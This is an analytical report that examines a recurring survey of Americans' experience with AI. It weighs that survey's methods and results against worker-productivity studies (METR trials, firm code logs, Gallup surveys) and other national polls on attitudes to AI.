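Despite these weaknesses, pollsters use opt-in panels, mainly to save money and time. Harris completed the September interviews in three days, and a probability sample of the same size would cost much more. SSRS, which has an interest in selling the alternative, accepts that an opt-in sample is sometimes the only feasible way to reach as many people as a client needs. A charity with a limited budget might reasonably prefer a rough result every month to a better one twice a year.

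Probability panels also have faults. In Pew's 2021 test, all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 percentage points, because people who join panels tend to be active citizens. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the correct figure.

The best argument for the monitor's approach is that a constant error doesn't affect a trend. If every edition overstates the true score by 10 points, the change from one edition to the next is still right. Just Capital evidently takes this seriously, since after it replaced SSRS with Harris for its yearly survey on business and halved the sample, it didn't compare two of the 2026 results with earlier years.

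The error can change even if the method stays constant, however. The scores could drift without any change in public experience if more respondents use AI to fill in their forms each month, or if keen AI users join the panel faster than other people. The monitor is probably still better at showing changes than levels, but a slow rise over many months would need confirmation from a survey that recruits people at random.

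### Two results that need explaining

Another way to test a survey is to compare its results with other sources. Two of the August figures are surprising enough to check this way.

The 57% who saw a positive effect on themselves as workers is too high to be a share of the whole public, because too many adults have no job. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 30% of adults answered "not working" to a question about losing their job to AI, which leaves at most 70% with work. The mismatch is larger still because many workers don't use AI at work. Gallup found that half of employees did in early 2026, and only 28% did so daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts work-related use of generative AI somewhat lower, at about 41% in November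 2025, and growing fast.

Half of 70% is 35%, so about a third of adults used AI at work, yet the monitor has 57% reporting a benefit. The figures could agree if the 57% excludes everyone who answered "I don't know." Even if every user reported a benefit, that group would have to be at least 39% of respondents. That is possible, but Just Capital pointed out that people were unsure about communities and unaware of financial gains, and it would be strange for it not to mention work too if two in five people couldn't answer that question.

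More likely, several things contributed. AI use at work had probably grown by August. Some employees benefit from AI without using it, for example when a colleague answers them faster or the company does well. Tom's Hardware reports that 65% of employees at companies with AI were positive about its effect on productivity and efficiency, so a majority of workers could plausibly have a favorable view. Retired people may have rated AI's usefulness for work in general. The panel may also contain too many AI users, or too many people who click on positive answers. The published data don't show how much each of these matters.

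The other surprise is that 23% of respondents saw a positive effect on the environment, although news coverage has mostly been about the electricity and water that data centers use. In its quarterly survey, Just Capital itself found that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year.

Some of the 23% may have had real reasons in mind, such as better weather forecasts, research on batteries or software that saves power in buildings. Others may like AI and have rated it well on every question without thinking much about this one. A few may have understood "environment" as their surroundings. In the earlier example with 6% bogus respondents, false answers would add about 5 of the 23 points, so they could inflate the result but are unlikely to explain all of it.

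Just Capital could test these explanations with the written answers it already has. If most people who gave a positive rating wrote about energy savings or climate research, they understood the question and had a view on it. If many wrote that AI is convenient or a great product, the score is weak evidence of how they see AI's effect on the environment. The September announcement quotes only one person on this subject, a 50-year-old man who objected to wasted water and energy.

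### What Just Capital has not published

Just Capital supplies the weighting variables and subgroup sizes only on request. AAPOR accepts instructions for obtaining such details in place of printing them, so this is a permissible arrangement, if not a convenient one. The public notes for the two editions also leave out:

- how Harris recruited the respondents, and whether it limited the work question to people with jobs
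- the share of people who answered "I don't know" to each question
- the model behind the credible interval, including its starting assumptions and any attempt to test them
- the checks for careless, repeated or machine-written interviews
- the rules for sorting written answers into themes.

Other organizations' reports show that publishing more detail is practical. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on a probability panel of similar size, gives the full distribution of answers to each question and breaks it down by party, age and AI use. A breakdown by AI use would be especially helpful for the monitor, because it would show whether the positive scores come mainly from frequent users. The "don't know" percentages would be the easiest to add. They would take one extra column in the results, and readers could use them to work out the true margins and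 see whether the 57% is believable.

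## Reported and measured productivity at work

When people explain a good rating in the monitor, they mostly write about getting more done at work. They are the best judges of whether a job feels easier with AI, but researchers have used larger surveys, controlled experiments and records of finished work to study whether they also produce more. The gains tend to get smaller as studies rely less on workers' own impressions and more on what companies deliver.

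### What workers report

The polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026, more than twenty times the number surveyed for an edition of the monitor. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that by the second quarter, 52% of employees used AI in their role, 30% at least a few times a week and 15% daily.

According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 65% of employees at AI-adopting organizations reported better productivity and efficiency in May. Only about 47% of all employees worked for such an organization, so those reporting gains made up roughly 31% of all employees. People who use AI without their employer's involvement would add to that share.

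Perceived gains vary with the kind and number of uses. Better productivity was reported by 68% of people who use AI for writing and editing and 77% of those who use it for coding. The share was 45% among people with one or two uses for AI and 90% among those with seven or more. Kemp warns that this doesn't prove that more uses bring greater gains, since people who already benefit a lot from AI will look for more ways to use it.

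These percentages don't measure the size of the gains. A clerk who saves ten minutes a week and a programmer who finishes in half the time can both answer "somewhat positive." For most people, the change seems to be limited to particular tasks. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reported that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. *AI at Work, Quantified* reported that in the February survey, only 31% of employees at organizations with AI said it had changed how they worked.

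A 2025 survey of workers around the world by ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, seems to contradict Gallup. Analyzing the survey in *AI powers into the workplace*, Hayes and Northup found that 30% of daily AI users were fully engaged at work, compared with 14% of people who never used AI. Daily users were about half as likely as non-users to be overloaded by stress, but four times as likely to say they were less productive than they could be.

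Both results can be right because the questions differ. Gallup asked what AI had done to people's productivity, while ADP Research asked people to compare their productivity with their potential. AI can raise both productivity and potential. An analyst who used to write two reports a week and now writes three may believe that five are possible. Hayes and Northup suggest another explanation, that people who hand work to AI feel they have accomplished less themselves.

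Just Capital's newsletter issue *34% of Workers Say AI Has Increased Their Workload* reports that 34% of workers said their workload had grown since their company started using AI, including 10% who said it had grown significantly. The issue doesn't give the sample size. The extra work came mostly from managing and checking what AI produced. Even so, 88% of the workers who said AI had changed their job called the change positive.

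The 88% excludes people whose jobs AI hasn't changed and people who have lost jobs to it. Workloads may also have grown for other reasons, such as staff cuts. Whittaker suggested that companies may be in an early period when training the AI takes more work than the AI saves. That may be too hopeful, because correcting a chatbot's draft usually doesn't train the chatbot. Employees will spend less time checking drafts if models make fewer mistakes or if people learn which drafts they can trust. For now, a positive rating doesn't mean that AI has reduced someone's workload.

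### Speed and value

A person can be right about how much faster a task goes with AI and still overstate what the company gains. Between February and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately (METR, 2026). Most were software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

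The answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If this takes one hour with AI and would take ten by hand, the researcher can report a tenfold speed-up. But the researcher hasn't saved nine hours if the dashboard wasn't worth building by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, treats its estimates of engineers' time savings as upper limits for the same reason. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something different.

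Even the value estimates may be too high. METR recruited partly through its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR's employees, who know the research on overestimation well, gave lower estimates than any other group, but they may be overcorrecting, or AI may help less with their work.

METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The 39-year-old man in the monitor who said he can do "10x the work" may be right about the amount, but the value of his work has probably grown by much less.

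### The 2025 trial

Surveys can't show how much people overestimate the time AI saves them, because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Researchers can estimate the actual savings by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI and which they do without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial of this kind, which used AI tools from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. On average, they had contributed for five years to the projects on which METR tested them.

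Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers who could use AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available. METR measured the change in completion time:

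change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The study then adjusted the result for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The developers forecast that AI would cut the time tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

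The developers reported their own completion time for each task. METR found a slowdown when it added up those times, yet the developers still believed that AI had made them faster. To judge the overall effect, they had to compare each task with a version of it that they had never done.

Becker and colleagues labeled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output and sitting idle. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

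The setting favored human experts. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Sixteen developers are also too few to represent programmers in general.

The trial is out of date as a measure of how useful AI is, because current models are far more capable. It still matters as evidence about human judgment, since a better model doesn't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. If the real gain is large, however, people are at least more likely to get its direction right.

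### Experiments with newer tools

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported a shift toward faster work:

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% |

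Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so chance alone could explain those savings. But METR believes the true savings were probably larger. More developers refused to join the second trial because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided anything that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time.

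METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks largely by itself) was running. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the effect of AI has grown.

In a later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), all participants used AI and had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because this compares two recent models, the gain over working without AI may be larger. But the pilot used a single task with an easily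 measured result, unlike most office work.

METR also found signs of a large effect in real work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Lorica (2026) summarizes METR's 11-week assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's researchers are also very unusual workers, with early access to some of the world's best models and the expertise to use them.

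Becker and colleagues cite earlier field studies in ordinary companies, including three experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in which developers' output rose by 14% to 51%. Those studies measured output by counting things like lines of code or batches of code submitted for review. AI can raise these counts without making anyone more productive, for example by writing longer code that does the same job.

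### From code to finished products

Company records can show whether the extra code leads to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used logs of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The logs cover work from the first lines of code to completed projects. Because firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't. This comparison works if the two groups would have changed similarly without AI.

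After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The number of tasks and projects they finished rose only slightly, and the rise wasn't statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no evidence that engineers were taking on bigger tasks, which would have hidden a real gain.

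Much of the gain disappeared during review, when colleagues check new code before the company uses it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed changes. Workers similarly told Just Capital that much of their added workload came from checking AI output.

Suppose, for example, that a new feature takes ten working days: three for writing code, two for review, and five for planning, testing and meetings. AI cuts the writing to one day, but the reviewers now have more code to check and need three days, so the feature takes nine days. The programmer can truthfully report writing code three times as fast, even though the company gets its features only about 11% faster.

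Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured larger effects, but the gains similarly shrank between coding and release. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%. They started or contributed to 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases. App stores also received more new releases without a matching increase in downloads or user reviews, so the public may have gained little from the additional apps.

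Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026, and AI agents have improved since then. Their results average across whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, so the effect on frequent users was probably larger. Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks, and an agent that can reliably check code would help with the worst of them. Much less is known about other jobs. Software companies record every change to their code, but schools have no comparable record to show whether AI helps teachers.

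### Why national figures show little

If millions of people are working faster, national statistics might show it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 measures of the US economy for signs that AI is transforming it. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

This test is demanding because the lab defines "transformation" as explosive, AI-driven growth. Useful but ordinary gains could leave most of the 12 measures unchanged. Even the strong evidence has other possible explanations. One of the two measures behind it, the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, was rising long before chatbots existed.

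Total factor productivity is more relevant to the monitor. It measures how much the economy produces beyond what changes in labor and capital can explain, so it should rise if people get more done with the same hours and equipment. The lab found no break from the recent growth in total factor productivity.

Part of the explanation is that AI users' gains are averaged across the whole workforce. Suppose the 30% of employees who use AI at least a few times a week each produce 10% more, and everyone else produces the same as before. If all employees contribute equally to the economy, total output rises by 3%, or about one percentage point a year over three years, which would be a big improvement. But if only a third of the extra work ends up in finished products, the gain is about a third of a point a year, and ordinary fluctuations in the statistics could easily hide it.

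Adoption was also incomplete. Allen cites Census Bureau data showing that only about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. But in a separate survey of senior leaders, firms using AI employed 78% of the labor force. The figures differ partly because most firms are small. The 78% can also include workers who don't use AI, since a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses it.

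Some gains don't appear in productivity statistics. An employee may use the time saved to take a proper lunch break or polish a presentation, which could improve the job without adding to measured output. Other gains cancel out. If every applicant for a job uses AI to write a better cover letter in less time, the employer still hires one person.

### Who gains

The benefits at work go disproportionately to people who were already doing well. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in 2026 that nearly 69% of American workers were satisfied with their jobs, the highest figure since it began asking in 1987. In a Conference Board opinion article, Rosenbaum and Schweyer (2026) reported that nearly 40% of workers said AI had improved their job satisfaction. Men were more likely than women to report this, and higher earners were far more likely than lower earners to report good experiences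 with AI. Workers whose employers offered training, support from managers and chances to experiment also did better.

Rosenbaum and Schweyer of the Conference Board say AI may leave half of the workforce behind. That probably overstates the harm so far, because their half combines people who are worried with people AI hasn't affected. Among employed workers, 30% said AI had made them more confident about their career prospects, and nearly a quarter said it had made them less confident.

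Gallup found a similar pattern by rank. Among leaders, 21% said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees who don't manage anyone. A director who spends the day reading and writing has more use for a chatbot than a warehouse worker does, and half of leaders used AI frequently, compared with only about a quarter of employees who don't manage anyone.

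It is difficult to tell how much of the advantage comes from AI. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, Gallup, 2026) found that employees who use AI report gains in speed and creativity, but are also more likely to already have good jobs. Someone with a supportive manager and interesting work would probably be fairly satisfied without AI. The same problem affects the comparison of engagement and stress in ADP Research's survey.

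The pattern can reverse within a single occupation. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies tended to find the largest gains among less experienced workers, whose results moved closer to those of more skilled workers. AI can give a new customer service agent the kind of answer an experienced one already knows.

However, beginners benefit only if they are hired. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at 25,000 firms that use ADP's payroll services. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year.

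Economists disagree about whether AI caused the decline among young workers. The lab cites research in Denmark by Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), who found the same pattern by age but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI is responsible, surveys of employees will miss some of the harm, because they leave out beginners who didn't get a job.

### Output and experience

Workers' reports that AI makes them more productive are good evidence of their experience. Gallup's far larger surveys support the monitor's finding that people who use AI at work tend to feel they benefit from it. These reports are more likely to be right about whether output rose than about how much. With current tools, a programmer who reports working faster is probably correct, at least on well-defined tasks. But a programmer who estimates working three times as fast may produce a much smaller gain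 for the employer, because colleagues have to check the work and the company may not need the extra output.

For other occupations, the evidence consists mostly of what workers report. An accountant's claim to be more productive may be as accurate as a programmer's, but AI's skill at writing code isn't evidence that it is. National figures can't confirm such claims either, since they are compatible with modest gains for many people and with large gains for a few.

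Workers can benefit from using AI even when their output doesn't rise. Some developers in METR's 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed them down on average. In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. Such hypothetical answers are unreliable, and some respondents named amounts above their estimated pay. Still, a worker who finds the job less tedious with AI has a good reason to choose "very positive" in the monitor, even if the company produces no more.

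## How other surveys ask about AI and what they find

Most national surveys find that Americans' views of AI are more negative than positive. Even when other pollsters ask about people's own lives, the results range from an even split to a clear majority expecting harm. The monitor's overall score, by contrast, was +35 in August. The surveys differ in subject, period covered, answer options and how they recruit respondents. Some pairs differ in only one or two of these ways, so comparing them can show roughly how much each difference matters.

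### Effects on people's own lives

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the monitor. From March 19 to 23, interviewers asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in their day-to-day lives. 55% said more harm, 34% said more good, and 11% had no opinion. Excluding those with no opinion, as the monitor does, gives a net score of -24.

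The question is about daily life, so Just Capital's complaint about polls that measure AI "in the abstract" doesn't apply to it. The sample was also good, since interviewers called randomly generated landline and cell phone numbers. Views had become more negative since April 2025, when Quinnipiac University asked the same question and 44% expected more harm and 38% more good.

The pessimism extended to people who use AI a lot. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% to 18%), but they still expected more harm than good by 50% to 43%. Households with incomes above $200,000 a year were the only income group that expected more good than harm.

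However, the question was about what AI *will* do. Only 21% of respondents said AI was already affecting their daily lives a lot, and 47% said it affected them only a little or not at all. So at least 34 of the 55 percentage points came from people who didn't report a large effect yet. Many of them were probably predicting harm they hadn't experienced. The interviewers had also just asked how concerned respondents were about AI and how far they trusted its information, which may have made them think of the risks.

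Pew Research Center asked about a more distant future, the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February survey of 5,119 adults from Pew's probability panel. Of these, 31% expected AI to affect them negatively, about a quarter expected it to affect them positively, and about three in ten expected equal amounts of both.

The same respondents were much happier with the chatbots they already used. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. Since only about half of adults used chatbots, roughly three in five users must have reported a benefit. This is good independent support for the monitor's productivity finding. It also shows that a population can report that AI tools are useful and still expect the technology to make their lives worse.

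YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, got more balanced forecasts. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 31% said AI's effects on their own lives would be positive and 28% said negative. Economist/YouGov (2026) interviewed another 1,604 from May 29 to June 1, and 28% chose "somewhat positive," 19% "somewhat negative" and 16% "very negative." If about 8% chose "very positive," as in April, about 36% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) described this result as a plurality expecting a positive effect, because "somewhat positive" was the most common answer.

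Two other surveys asked about the present or the past, as the monitor does. For YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 2,177 adult citizens rated how positive or negative the effects of several technologies on their own lives "have been." For AI, 30% chose a positive answer, 26% a negative one, and 35% neither. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. The polling company Ipsos ran that survey for ABC News and the Washington Post from October 9 to 13, between the monitor's second and third rounds of interviews.

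| Survey | Field dates, 2026 | Sample | Period asked about | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | Random phone numbers | Future | 34% | 55% | -24 |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew) | February 17–23 | Probability panel | Next 20 years | about 25% | 31% | about -7 |
| YouGov | March 31 – April 2 | Opt-in panel | Future | 31% | 28% | +3 |
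| YouGov | February 18 – March 1 | Opt-in panel | So far | 30% | 26% | +4 |
| ABC News | October 9–13 | Probability panel | Present | 50% | 49% | +1 |
| The monitor | August 13–17 | Very probably opt-in | So far | 56% | 21% | +35 |

The scores of +1, +3 and +4 are too close to zero for samples of these sizes to show which side is ahead. The monitor's score is at least 30 points higher than any of the others.

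### Effects on society and general feelings

People are more negative when asked about AI's effect on society. In the October survey for ABC News, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. YouGov found a split of 46% to 31% in its survey that ended on April 2. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reported that in Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years and 16% expected a positive one.

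Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a yearly survey with Bentley University in which 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said it does more good than harm, and 52% said it does equal amounts of both. The share seeing more harm was 40% in 2023 and 31% in 2025, so the 2026 rise returned it to about its 2023 level. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, that share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

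Pew has a long-running question about feelings instead of effects. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) found that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both. People can benefit from AI and still worry about its spread, so these figures don't quite measure whether people think AI is good or bad, though they are often quoted that way.

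The trend is also less dramatic than the gap suggests. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while AI became much more capable and far more people started using it. Concern has neither fallen with good experiences nor risen with growing familiarity.

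Axios publishes a broader monthly index with the survey company CivicScience, combining answers on six subjects. Four cover AI's expected effects on the economy, employment, society and quality of life, and the other two cover support for developing AI and building more data centers. Someone who finds AI useful but doesn't want a data center nearby would therefore lower the index. More than 7,300 people answered online from October 1 to 26, and the result was 41.8 out of 100. If 50 means an even balance, that corresponds to a net score of about -16.

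Of the six, only economic growth had a positive score, at +10, while the score for creating jobs was -30.4. Berkowitz interpreted this as a gap between the effects people expect AI to have collectively and individually. That isn't quite right, because the number of jobs in the country is as collective a matter as growth. The two scores fit better with a belief that the economy will grow without needing as many workers.

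In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of the research website Our World in Data compared five surveys to find out whether the negative results depend on wording. He included only surveys with probability samples: the Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac and Ipsos surveys already described, and one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, even though the questions differed widely, so the impression of a skeptical public can't be the result of one badly worded poll.

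Roser's title goes a little too far. The Ipsos result he discusses is about AI's effect on society. When the same people rated AI's effect on themselves, they split 50% to 49% in AI's favor, which is effectively a tie. The negative majority can therefore disappear depending on how a pollster asks.

### Expectations about jobs

The most widely shared expectation about AI is that it will reduce the number of jobs. Gallup found that 79% of adults expected fewer US jobs within 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. When Pew Research Center asked about the next 20 years, 71% expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University set no time limit and found 70%, up from 56% a year earlier, and YouGov found 64%. In the Pew, Quinnipiac and YouGov surveys, only 5% to 7% expected more jobs.

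The surveys' figures differ partly because of how many people said they weren't sure. In YouGov's survey 18% did, and without them its figure would be 78%.

Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac survey, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. YouGov found that 64% of adults expected fewer jobs in the country, while 41% of workers expected fewer in their own industry and 36% were concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut. Tamilla Triantoro, a Quinnipiac professor who commented on the poll, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out.

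People can be right to rate AI as good for themselves and bad for the country, so such ratings don't prove wishful thinking. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine workers in ten would be correct in saying that they still had theirs. Similarly, the monitor's respondents may sincerely give both ratings because they know that a majority can benefit a little from AI while a minority loses a lot.

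### Just Capital's five-year question

Just Capital's quarterly survey asks the public whether AI will be a net positive or a net negative for society within five years, and the answers are the opposite of the usual result for questions about society. *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) reported that 58% chose positive and 42% negative. Harris interviewed the 2,052 adults online in early October 2025. If people simply rated their own lives well and society badly, most should have chosen negative.

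The share choosing positive then rose to 66% in January 2026 and 70% in April, but from January on, Just Capital surveyed only people who used AI or had some interest in using it or learning about it. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) warned in a footnote that this excluded about 28% of the original population, and that readers should treat changes as directional, not as precise trends.

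Simple arithmetic shows how much the exclusion matters. In January, 66% of the 72% who qualified is about 48% of all the adults Harris approached. If 38% of the excluded people would have chosen positive, the total would have been 58%, exactly the same as in October. That rate may even be too high. In an Economist/YouGov poll in March, only 4% of those who had seen AI used but never used it expected mostly positive effects on society, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). (They could also answer that the effects would be equally good and bad, which Just Capital's respondents couldn't.)

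The April figure is better evidence of a rise. Harris excluded only 20% of people, so 70% of those who qualified is 56% of everyone. If just one in ten of the excluded people were positive, the total would match October's 58%. Opinion in Harris's samples therefore probably held steady or improved somewhat, but by much less than 12 points. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) nevertheless called the rise from 58% to 70% "the most consistent positive trend in the survey."

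Other pollsters found the opposite trend over roughly the same period. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of people expecting more harm from AI in daily life rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's surveys, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose by 8 points in Gallup's. Neither organization excluded people who weren't interested in AI.

The screening can't explain the first result, because the October 2025 sample wasn't screened that way. A year later, ABC News also reported a survey in which nearly everyone gave either a positive or a negative answer about AI's effect on society, and only 42% were positive. Views probably worsened a little in between, and one question asked about five years ahead while the other asked about the present. Still, a 16-point difference in the positive share is large for two questions on the same subject with similar choices.

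### Own life and society

The effect of asking about people's own lives rather than society is the easiest to isolate, because several pollsters put both questions to the same people. The net score for people's own lives was 16 points higher than the score for society in the ABC News poll and about 20 points higher in Pew's survey and both YouGov surveys. The gap was similar even though the surveys used different samples, scales and periods, so it seems to be a stable feature of how Americans think about AI. Just Capital's young respondents were also more hopeful about their own lives than about the country.

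AI isn't the only technology that people rate this way. YouGov asked about six technologies on the same scale, and the answers give these net scores:

| Technology | Own life | Society | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | +68 | +74 | -6 |
| Television | +47 | +43 | 4 |
| Smartphones | +54 | +41 | 13 |
| The internet | +65 | +51 | 14 |
| AI | +4 | -16 | 20 |
| Social media | +5 | -28 | 33 |

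For five of the six items, people rated the effects on their own lives more positively than the effects on society. For technology in general, 62% said the effects on their own lives had been positive, while 49% said so of the effects on society.

The gap is widest for social media and AI, the two technologies with the worst reputations. People's tendency to think they manage better than everyone else can't alone explain this, because it should produce a gap for computers too. One likely reason is that people judge society partly from the news, and news about social media and AI is often about harm to strangers. Another is that the harm may be real but concentrated among some people. A parent can enjoy sharing photos with relatives and reasonably believe that social media is bad for teenagers. These surveys don't show which reason matters more.

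Respondents also evidently think AI is better for their own work than for workers in general. In April 2026, Just Capital asked the public which groups benefit from companies' use of AI. Only 32% said workers do, while 72% said shareholders do. In the monitor four months later, 57% of those who rated AI's effect on themselves as workers said it was positive. Harris ran both surveys, and the April sample left out people with no interest in AI, so its respondents should have been more enthusiastic.

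So the choice of subject explains part of the disagreement. If the monitor had asked about society, its August score might have been between +15 and +20, close to the net score of +16 (58% against 42%) from Just Capital's five-year question in October 2025. But that is still far above the scores of about -15 that other pollsters get for society, so something else must also be raising Just Capital's results.

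### Present and future

The monitor's high score may be due to its focus on what AI has done so far, since many people expect the harm to come later. The monitor's own results seem to support this, with an outlook score 20 points below the overall score in August. The difference between the ABC News and Quinnipiac surveys also seems to support it. Both used probability samples and asked about the respondent's own life, and nearly everyone chose between good and bad. ABC News asked about the present and found people evenly divided, while Quinnipiac asked what AI will do and found that 55% expected more harm.

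YouGov's two surveys are a cleaner test, and they suggest the opposite. The first asked what AI's effects on people's own lives "have been," and the second, about five weeks later, asked what they "will be," on the same scale. The net scores were +4 and +3 for people's own lives, and -16 both times for society. With samples of this size, the true difference could be several points, but it is very unlikely to be 20.

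The two kinds of evidence are consistent if something other than the tense caused the drop elsewhere. Just Capital's outlook question is about more than the respondent, so some people will answer with society in mind. The word "harm" in Quinnipiac's question may have made people think of injuries, scams and lost jobs more than "bad" would have. Pew's question covers 20 years, which is long enough for people to imagine much more powerful AI than YouGov's respondents may have had in mind.

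Whether a question asks about the present or the future may still affect some people's answers. A 25-year-old who is pleased with a chatbot today but expects it to take over entry-level work has good reason to answer the two questions differently. But the surveys don't show that asking about the future by itself lowers the score across the whole population.

### Answer options

The answer options a survey offers make a large difference, mainly to the share of positive answers. In the Economist/YouGov poll of March 6 to 9, respondents could say that AI's effects on society would be "entirely" or "mostly" positive or negative, or equally both. 47% chose a negative answer, 16% a positive one and 27% "equally." About three weeks later, another YouGov survey used "very" and "somewhat," with "neither positive nor negative" as the middle option. The negative share was almost the same at 46%, but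 the positive share nearly doubled to 31%.

People who like AI often see drawbacks too. A teacher who thinks AI will help students on the whole, but also make cheating easier, can comfortably choose "somewhat positive." If the nearest positive answer is "mostly positive," "equally" may seem more accurate. This is a good reason not to treat the 9% in Gallup's and Pew's surveys as the share of Americans who think well of AI. Roser also noted how many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. The monitor offers "somewhat positive" and has no "equally" option, so a positive answer is easier to give there than in Gallup's survey.

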